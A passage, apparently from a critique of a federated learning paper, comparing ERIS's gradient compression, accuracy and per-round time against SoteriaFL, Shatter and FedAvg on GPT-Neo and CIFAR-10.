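ERIS also used much more aggressive compression than SoteriaFL's 5%, especially on the reviews, where each client sent 0.012% of its entries. At that rate, 25 clients together could update at most 0.3% of the model's weights in a round and about 7% in 22 rounds, yet accuracy fell by only half a point. This result is surprising, and other researchers should check it before relying on it. On CIFAR-10, accuracy held steady until clients sent fewer than 0.29% of their entries.

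ERIS's largest advantage is in the minimum time per round. For GPT-Neo, SoteriaFL needs 2,730 seconds and Shatter 780, compared with 468 for ERIS. FedAvg's time of 5,200 seconds is calculated for a central server with the same connection as each client, 20 megabytes per second. Servers normally have faster connections. With one ten times as fast, the server could serve all ten clients at their full speed, and FedAvg would take 520 seconds.
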